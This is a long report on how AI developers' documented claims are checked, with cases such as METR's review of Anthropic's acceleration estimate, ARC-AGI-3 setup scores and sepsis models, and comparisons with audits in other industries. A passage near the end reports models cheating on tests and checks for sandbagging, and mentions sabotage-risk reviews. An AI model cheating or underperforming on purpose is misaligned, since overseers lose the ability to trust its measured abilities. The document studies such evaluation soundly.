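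The 2025 Transparency Index gives a more favourable picture of security, with eight of its 13 companies describing how they prevent theft or unauthorised release of their weights. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to new disclosures that companies made for the index. IBM, for example, had scored zero on the White House commitment but earned the point in the index. The two tests differ, though, because Wang and colleagues also looked for programmes against insider threats and limits on staff access.

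### Who tests the models

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined whether evidence about foundation models comes from their developers or from outsiders. It covered 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. It looked for tests or figures on bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

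Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But only the developer has authoritative information about where the data came from, what training cost and how it treated its data workers. In interviews, developers indicated that they give such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures help to sell the product or comply with a rule.

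The comparison probably favors the outside papers somewhat. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside papers about these social impacts and included only peer-reviewed ones, whereas a developer's release report has to cover everything about a model. A paper devoted to bias should treat it more thoroughly. The finding that developers now report less on bias and the environment does not depend on this comparison, so it is stronger evidence of a problem.

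Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a database that combines test results from many sources and flags missing information. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks (standard tests) and about 102,000 results. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, either the developer or outsiders had reported a score, but not both.

Developers were the only source for about 15% of results on benchmarks for AI agents and under 1% on safety benchmarks, so most results reported by only one organisation in these categories came from outsiders. Nobody has a second result to compare them with. When several organisations did report the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Chance or different settings could explain many of these gaps, but reports usually omit the settings. About 96% of results lacked at least one basic detail needed for a rerun, such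 as the maximum length of the model's answers.

Developers did worse than outsiders in the one direct comparison. For 180 combinations that both had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. The zero may partly reflect gaps in the database, because Reuel and colleagues collected results through automatic converters, leaderboards and volunteers, and could have missed settings that a developer gave in a long PDF. Their finding that the typical benchmark has only 10.7% of the recommended documentation has a similar weakness, since they had matching background records for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks.

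In November 2026, *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reviewed the technical reports of 40 open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. Türkoğlu drew the reports at random, balanced by year, from 64 eligible reports published since 2020. Only eight of the 40 contained any third-party evaluation.

| What the report contains | Reports, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Amount of training data, in tokens | 29 |
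| Computing power used | 12 |
| Any third-party evaluation | 8 |
| Fresh tests of all the rival models it compares itself with | 8 |
| Results from more than one training run | 4 |
| Training data described well enough to rebuild the mixture | 2 |

Even the count of eight may be too high, since it includes the report on Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, because that report mentions an "independent human evaluation". Most of the reports also gave little support for what they presented as new. They made 73 claims to a new design or training method, and only 19 came with a controlled comparison of the model with and without the new feature.

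Two language models read the reports, a third settled their disagreements, and a program confirmed that each supporting quotation appeared in the text. No person has checked the results. The two models agreed well on whether a report contained third-party evaluation but poorly on whether it described the data fully, so the figure of two for full data description is the least reliable in the table. The sample also leaves out the worst-documented models, because Türkoğlu could include only those whose entry in a widely used software library links to a paper. A model with no third-party evaluation in its release report may have had plenty later, since anyone can download and test it.

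### Two readings of a low score

A company with a low score may have poor practices, or good ones it hasn't disclosed. The 11 zeros for weight security could reflect either. Suppose five of the 16 companies protected their weights well and said so, while the other 11 said nothing. The published scores would be the same if seven of those 11 also had good security, making 12 in all, or if only two did, making seven.

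Developers clearly withhold some information deliberately. Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of the Transparency Index's 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary. Amazon acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose information for 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30. Google gave specific reasons for some of these. It said, for example, that details about training data could help attackers tamper with it, and that figures on computing power could reveal its methods to rivals. Anthropic presumably knows how much computing power it used, so its failure to score the point for disclosing it isn't evidence of careless record keeping.

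Silence is more suspicious when a company could disclose something easily and safely. Publishing a policy that protects whistleblowers takes almost no effort and gives competitors nothing useful. The Future of Life Institute found no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and this counts against them more than a refusal to discuss chips would. Silence about training data is the least suspicious. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing it, so a company with carefully licensed data and one with pirated books might both follow their lawyers' advice and say nothing. Silence about risk test results falls somewhere in between, because good results could attract customers but bad ones could be used in court.

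### Two readings of a high score

IBM scored 95 points in the Transparency Index, the highest score in the index's history. It was the only company to describe its licensed data sources and one of two to give the cost of building its model, which it estimated at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Buyers and researchers can use and question such information, which they can't do when a rival publishes nothing.

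A high score partly reflects skill and effort in answering the questions. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the index's sample answers, which is sensible and probably made them clearer, but the score does not show whether IBM spent $10 million. Not every point concerns a serious risk. IBM earned one for explaining how it prevents theft of its model's weights, although anyone can download them.

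A developer's practice can also be worse than its documents suggest. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a person may say about the company. A scorer who had read only the policy would have given Meta credit for it.

### Where the rankings agree and differ

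Eight companies appear in both the 2025 Transparency Index and the summer 2026 AI Safety Index. In both, Anthropic ranks first among the eight, and Mistral and xAI are in the bottom three. The rank correlation is about 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order. This agreement supports either index less than it appears to, because both rely heavily on the same companies' own documents and favor companies that cooperate.

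The two indices rank developers differently mostly because their questions differ. DeepSeek ranks fourth of the eight developers on transparency but seventh on safety. It published a good deal about its model's design and training, earning 75% of the transparency points for basic model information, but its reports contain little about risks. OpenAI earned none of the points for basic model information but 60% of those for risks, and it ranks third on transparency and second on safety.

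OpenAI also came first on the White House commitments, which concern safety testing and public reporting far more than data or computing power. IBM, by far the most transparent company in 2025, was not in the top six. Those six companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. A year later, Wan and colleagues gave five of the six (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) between 31 and 46 points each out of 100.

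A customer who wants to know whether a developer tests for dangerous abilities would therefore learn little from the developer's total transparency score. The scores for risks and safeguards are more useful, and on those OpenAI and Anthropic do about as well as AI21 Labs, which scored at least 20 points higher overall. An employer worried about bias in the applicant tool needs evidence about the training data, and nearly every developer says less about that than about anything else.

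## What happened when documented claims were checked

Checking whether a developer's statement is true requires comparing it with the tests, records or conduct it describes. Outsiders have done this for only a few AI products.

The applicant-ranking tool illustrates three different faults. Its maker states that it tested the tool on 20,000 applications that were not in its training data. If 5,000 of them were, the company did not run the test as stated. If it ran the test properly but a hospital recruiting nurses finds a much wider gap between women and men, the result does not carry over to other conditions. And if the company concludes from overall shortlisting rates of 18% and 19% that its tool treats women fairly, the result does not support the claim, because those rates hide the gap in engineering jobs.

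In the last two cases the developer's figure is correct. Outsiders often need internal records to tell which fault has occurred. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation, or enough detail to judge whether its conclusions generalise and whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

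In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it in a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As summarised in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold requires that capabilities are improving, or that Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI is a plausible cause.

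For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, compared Anthropic's public report with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold and that the public report had understated the acceleration.

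The private report was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

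Anthropic's claim was stronger than its figures justified. Its best estimate was 1.97, just below the threshold of 2, so "not yet" was a defensible summary of what the company believed. But the estimate's wide uncertainty did not justify a flat statement that the threshold had not been reached, and readers of the public version could not see how close the estimate was.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this estimate. Anthropic's scores on a composite of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as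 fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

The two organisations were also measuring slightly different things, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. Anthropic compared its research with how fast it would go without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18, so AI would be making its research about 1.6 times as fast. The calculation is crude because the contributions may multiply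 rather than add, but Anthropic's sentence could be literally true even if METR's central figures are right. Some of METR's evidence also dates from after the August report, which covered the period to 15 July.

Anthropic has since moved towards METR's view. In a securities filing in early November, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. Its stated reason was what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

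### What METR saw and could not show

An outsider with only public data could hardly have made this finding. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the released models alone fit a different explanation, in which progress was steady except for a sudden jump with Claude Mythos. Scores for unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain. METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic staff, so it could place models the company never released on the same timeline as the others.

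Over eleven weeks from August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They neither requested nor received hands-on access to the unreleased models. METR therefore checked Anthropic's public claim against the company's own records, and would have missed an error in the scores Anthropic supplied unless other data contradicted it.

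Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a list of what it had seen but could not describe, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, notes that the missing parts include the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

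A reader who did not want to rely on Anthropic's word in August therefore has to rely on METR's in November. METR is more credible on this point because it took no payment from Anthropic and had no threshold of its own to stay below, but it still has interests at stake. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, after which a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic withdrew a check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, so any public statement by Anthropic on that subject remains as unchecked as before.

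The assessment includes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure is consistent with overall AI progress being only twice as fast, because researchers' labour is just one input. Cotra reasons that if better methods and more computing power both drive progress, doubling the overall rate requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. If finding better methods depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because good ideas also get harder to find, she puts the necessary speed-up today at around ten. If progress has doubled, quoting 12 as the speed-up in AI progress would overstate it by a factor of six, even if every employee had answered accurately.

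### One model, 100% and 70.3%

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, certifies scores on hidden games and has an academic panel audit its process, according to its announcement of the verification programme. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

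The difference is in the software around the model, of which ARC Prize uses two versions. The standard version is a minimal interface, the same for every company, that lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other lets a company use its own memory-management tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

| Model | Standard setup | Company's own setup |
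|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The choice of setup changes which model comes first. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by about two points in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists the higher scores. It loses by almost nine points on the standard setup, based on the scores in Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 reviews of the two models. A buyer choosing between them could be misled even though the scores are correct.

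OpenAI has a reasonable case for its own setup. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored just 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this understated what the model could do. ARC Prize replied, The Decoder also reports, that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. The higher scores did not come from spending more. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the run that scored 99.9% cost $19,000, and the run that scored 62.7% cost $26,000.

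The higher figure matters more to a customer who will use OpenAI's own tools, and the lower one to a customer who will plug the model into a plain interface. Either figure can mislead when it is reported without its setup. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9% in its opening lines, while ARC Prize published both numbers the same day. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also objected that OpenAI had used the score to declare an era of artificial general intelligence. That objection is about what the score supports, so it would apply even if the model had scored 99.9% on both setups.

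In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had managed about 2%. The research group Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, let it compute for longer, or tested it on a different set of problems. OpenAI had also adapted the released version for speed and everyday use. These differences don't make the December figure false, but it did not carry over to the product that customers could buy. OpenAI had also funded the benchmark and had access to many of its problems, which gave outsiders a reason to question the test, though nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on them.

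### From a score to a broad claim

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) proposes asking what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. The guide distinguishes things that can be measured directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract qualities such as intelligence. A high score in arithmetic supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator but is little evidence that it is intelligent. The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected set of multiple-choice science questions that companies often cite as evidence of "reasoning". An outsider can rerun GPQA, get the company's exact score, and still have no evidence that the model reasons well on problems without four options to choose from.

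The same question applies to safety claims, where more may depend on the answer. Before the August report, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk from automating AI research, and found the evidence inadequate for the conclusion. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, and METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also objected that the argument overlooked that research could accelerate substantially before AI could fully automate it. Even if Anthropic reported every survey answer correctly, a reader could not have concluded that acceleration posed no danger. Nine months later, METR estimated a doubling, with people still doing much of the most important work.

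### Sepsis alerts and X-rays

Medicine has some of the clearest comparisons, because hospitals find out what happened to the patients. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's own documents reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

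Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on about 38,500 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. Differences between hospitals' patients and between definitions of sepsis could also explain part of the gap. Even so, hospitals that had relied on the published range without local tests were getting much worse performance than they expected. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data.

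A later study from the same university suggests another explanation. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined over 77,000 hospital stays and varied which of the model's predictions they counted. The AUC was 0.87, better than Epic had claimed, when they counted predictions from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model may have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. All three figures are accurate, but a doctor who wants an early warning needs the last one, and a developer that reported only the first would be claiming a benefit that its test did not measure.

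Commercial products sometimes do well in outside tests. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave chest X-rays from 386 patients to seven products that look for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancer. Four did better than the average of the human readers, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.93, against 0.81 for the readers. Buyers who assumed that every vendor exaggerates would have missed this good software. The other three products were not clearly better than the readers, so a buyer who picked at random would have had a 43% chance of getting one of them.

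### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools to screen applicants to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of that enforcement.

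The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied heavily on complaints but had received only two. When the auditors called the city's helpline to ask about automated hiring tools, three-quarters of their calls did not reach the right place. Most applicants also don't know that software ranked them, so a low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers obey the law.

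The Comptroller's cases are only potential violations because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's decision, and the employer is the first to judge whether it does. Wright and colleagues (2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the other employers were presumably breaking the law, while some used no such tool or believed that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers could not tell from the websites which employers were which, so they could not count the missing audits as violations.

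Under such a law, the maker of the applicant tool could have clients in all of these groups. An official who read only the clients' websites might find nothing wrong, but would probably find several that needed an audit after asking each client how recruiters use the rankings.

### An alleged breach of a safety framework

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a watchdog can now compare a developer's framework with what the developer did. The Midas Project, an advocacy group, did this in February 2026, Fortune reported, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as its first with "high" cybersecurity capability. The group alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model pursuing its own aims, that OpenAI had not put these in place, and that it had therefore broken the law.

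OpenAI denied this. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only when a model had both high cybersecurity capability and the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests had shown no sign of the second ability, and that it was confident it had complied.

If the watchdog reads the framework correctly, OpenAI did not do what it had stated. If OpenAI's reading is correct, the question is whether its tests were good enough to rule out long-term independence, which they measured only indirectly. Outsiders can examine the wording but not the full test records. OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence, and a developer has little reason to write clearly if every ambiguity is resolved in its favor. Still, the allegation is one group's reading and should not count as an established breach.

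### Claims that held up

METR disputed one claim but confirmed a more important one, that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. The confirmation received much less attention than the dispute. Earlier in the year, for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR had examined an unredacted version of Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its users or developer. METR found that the evidence was generally represented clearly, but wanted more analysis in places. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could also look for omissions that would mislead the public.

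A FrontierMath claim has also been confirmed. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier. QbitAI, a technology news site, reported in September 2026 that the score was 97.6%, which rounds to OpenAI's figure, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. o3's result on the same benchmark had earlier fallen from 25% to 10%.

The value of a confirmation depends on what the checker examined. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such reviewers can find bad reasoning and missing evidence, but if the report misstates a test result, they will probably repeat the mistake. METR (2026) based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a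 questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR added a small number of its own tests over ten working days. If these agree with Anthropic's scores, they provide some evidence that the other scores are sound, but nobody outside the company has rerun most of the 212 benchmarks.

A developer's statements can also make an outside test more informative. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it worried that the model might be hiding its abilities. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a checklist that OpenAI answered, and the answers raised METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating but helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. False checklist answers would have had to be consistent with both that reasoning and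 the test scores.

### Why the cases give no rate of false claims

The share of claims that failed in the cases above mostly reflects how those cases came to be published.

Outsiders tend to check claims that already look doubtful, and a false claim makes a better paper or news story than a confirmed one. Suppose developers make 1,000 checkable claims, of which 50 (5%) are false. Researchers check 100 that look suspicious and find that 20 are false. They publish 18 of the 20 false claims but only 8 of the 80 confirmed ones. In the published record, 18 of 26 claims (69%) are false, almost fourteen times the true rate.

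Selection can also make developers look better than they are. A company that invites an evaluator in can first correct the claims it will let the evaluator check and withhold the rest. If it offers 100 claims that it has carefully rechecked, perhaps one will fail, and the published failure rate will be 1%. Whatever its reason, Anthropic's decision to drop the check on its computing power had a similar effect, because it left one result out of the public record, and nobody knows whether the claim would have passed.

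Some faults come to light only because the developer reports them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its Risk Report that filters meant to stop its models from helping people build bioweapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described this as the most serious matter in the report. An outsider who tested the public product would have found the filters working. If such disclosures count as failures, frank companies will have worse records than secretive ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured by how much Anthropic had voluntarily revealed, but only assuming it was not silently leaving out the worst.

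The number of failures also depends on how hard the checker looks. Among the same 32 companies, New York's city officials reported a failure rate of 3%, while the state's auditors reported about one potential problem for every two companies. The number depends on the definition of a false claim as well, because Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2", OpenAI's 99.9% and Epic's AUC were each accurate in some sense.

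To estimate how often developers' documented claims are false, researchers would have to list all the checkable claims in a set of documents, draw a random sample, try to check each one, and publish all the results. They would have to report separately any claims that a developer refused to let them check. If 5 of 100 sampled claims were false, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 11%. If developers also refused checks on another 20 of the 100, the share of false claims in the sample could be anywhere from 5% to 25%.

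## Evidence on self-declaration from other industries

Nobody has yet drawn a random sample of AI developers' claims and checked them all. Economists came close to this with factory pollution reports in the Indian state of Gujarat, and also changed the rules for half the factories to see whether the reports became more truthful.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that the plant chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with strict safeguards on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports. Yet plants could buy a report for as little as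 10,000 rupees (about $200), when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment tested how reliable third-party audits are when the audited company chooses the auditor, so it did not test self-declaration directly.

The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules:

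- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

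Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. In backchecks at the same plants, 59% exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. The auditors seem to have picked numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked odd.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Assuming that auditors never reported a breach that did not exist, the paper's figures imply that roughly 66% of the readings reported as compliant under the old rules really were, compared with roughly 92% under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement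 did not come from better firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants. A few very dirty comparison plants contributed to this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, since more truthful reports gave plants a reason to clean up where a bad reading would bring a heavy penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

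Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the backcheckers might have started to collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

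The same conflict of interest exists in AI. Under the Illinois law, a large frontier developer will choose and pay its own auditor, and can switch to a more agreeable one the next year. In this respect, the law resembles Gujarat's old rules more than the new ones. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop AI companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

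Backchecks could work even better for AI than for factories, because a second tester can run the same questions on a saved copy of the same model, while a chimney's emissions change from day to day. Random assignment of auditors would be harder. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, but few organisations can assess a frontier model, and each needs weeks to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need this kind of time to learn about a client.

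AI also has few numerical limits like Gujarat's 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre. Without one, a backchecker who disagrees with an auditor about whether a risk is "acceptable" can't show that the auditor was wrong. China's pass marks for chatbots are an exception, and Chinese officials could look for the pattern found in Gujarat. A cluster of self-assessed results just above the 90% pass mark would suggest that providers were adjusting their samples or judgements.

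### Defence contractors' cybersecurity scores

American defence contractors that hold sensitive military information must meet 110 security requirements published by NIST. They score themselves, starting from 110 and subtracting one, three or five points for each requirement they have not met, so the lowest possible score is −203. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) rates confidence in the result as "Low" because "it is a self-generated score". Government staff can carry out a more thorough assessment, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires contractors to give them access to facilities, systems and personnel.

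The most striking figure on the accuracy of these scores has a weak source. HCRS, which sells compliance services, said in a press release that audits had found errors at 75% of the contractors that claimed to meet every requirement. HCRS took the figure from another company and did not describe the sample. The 75% would presumably include a contractor that met 109 of the 110 requirements.

According to the US Justice Department, the contractor MORSECORP reported a security score of 104 in 2021. A consultant it had hired told it in 2022 that the true score was −142, but MORSECORP did not correct the record until 2023, after receiving a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million to settle the case. Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score* points out that the government had no instrument other than the score when it awarded contracts.

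Many contractors nevertheless give themselves poor scores. CyberSheath, another seller of compliance services, surveyed 302 contractors and reported an average score of 51 in August 2026. The previous year's average, 33, was the first positive one since the surveys began. For years the rules required contractors to have a score on file but set no minimum, so they risked little by honestly reporting a low one. Under newer rules, many contractors need at least 88 points even for conditional approval, which gives them a reason to inflate their scores.

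US defense contractors have become less confident in their own cybersecurity scores as those scores have risen. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) reports that 65% of contractors were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024. Contractors may be inflating their scores more, or may have learned how strict an outside assessor would be.

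The Department of Defense announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to move away from a "self-attestation" model (Federal Register, 2024). Its second phase would have required many contractors to get certified by an outside firm from 10 November 2026. But on 13 July the department, now called the Department of War, suspended that phase and kept the self-assessments. It did so because prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors were driving small contractors out, according to *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026). SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that officials later received over 1,100 responses from industry, and more than half supported the pause. Government staff are still assessing some contractors during the pause.

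The Cyber AB (2026), the only body that accredits CMMC assessors, calls self-assessment "a failed methodology". It would lose its main business without outside certification, so its opinion deserves little weight on its own. More usefully, it admits that when it had to meet the same 110 requirements, its self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed. It explains that IT staff who report a gap to their managers may seem to be reporting their own poor performance. Safety engineers at an AI company could face the same problem even if their managers want the truth.

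Assessors were in short supply. About 2,000 contractors have obtained the certificate since early 2025, while the department expected roughly 77,000 to need one eventually. Certifying the rest at that pace would take about sixty years, but the pace would have risen once certification became compulsory, and the Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028.

Outside assessors need supervision too. The DoD Inspector General found that the department had no process to verify that the Cyber AB authorised only firms that met all the requirements.

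This case is closer to AI disclosure scoring than Gujarat is, because contractors also reduce their answers to a long list of questions about their own practices to one number. An AI scoring body could easily print the same "Low" confidence rating beside any score based only on a developer's documents. The suspension is also a warning for Illinois, because few auditors exist yet to carry out its first audits.

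### App privacy labels and website seals

Since December 2020, Apple has required app developers to fill in a privacy label that lists the data their app collects. Apple noted in the early small print that it had not verified the information. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) studied 1,759 iPhone apps and recorded which servers they contacted when first opened. About 22% of the apps had labels declaring that the app collected no data. Of these apps, 69% contacted a known tracking company, compared with 92% of the others.

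The labels were therefore often misleading but not worthless. On these figures, about 14% of all the apps contacted no tracker when first opened, compared with 31% of the apps whose developers declared no data collection. Contact with a tracker does not prove that a label is false, because Apple exempts some data from disclosure, and an app that contacts no tracker at first may send data later.

Some false labels are honest mistakes. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, watched 12 developers fill in labels for their own apps. The developers reported too much as well as too little, because they misread Apple's definitions or did not know what other companies' code in their apps did. A company that builds an applicant-ranking tool on another company's language model has a similar difficulty, since it can't describe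 training data it has never seen.

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites largely on the basis of the sites' self-assessments. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that held the seal with several hundred thousand other popular sites, using automated safety tests that looked for spam, unwanted software and similar problems. About 5.4% of the sites with a seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others, so a site with the seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as one without it.

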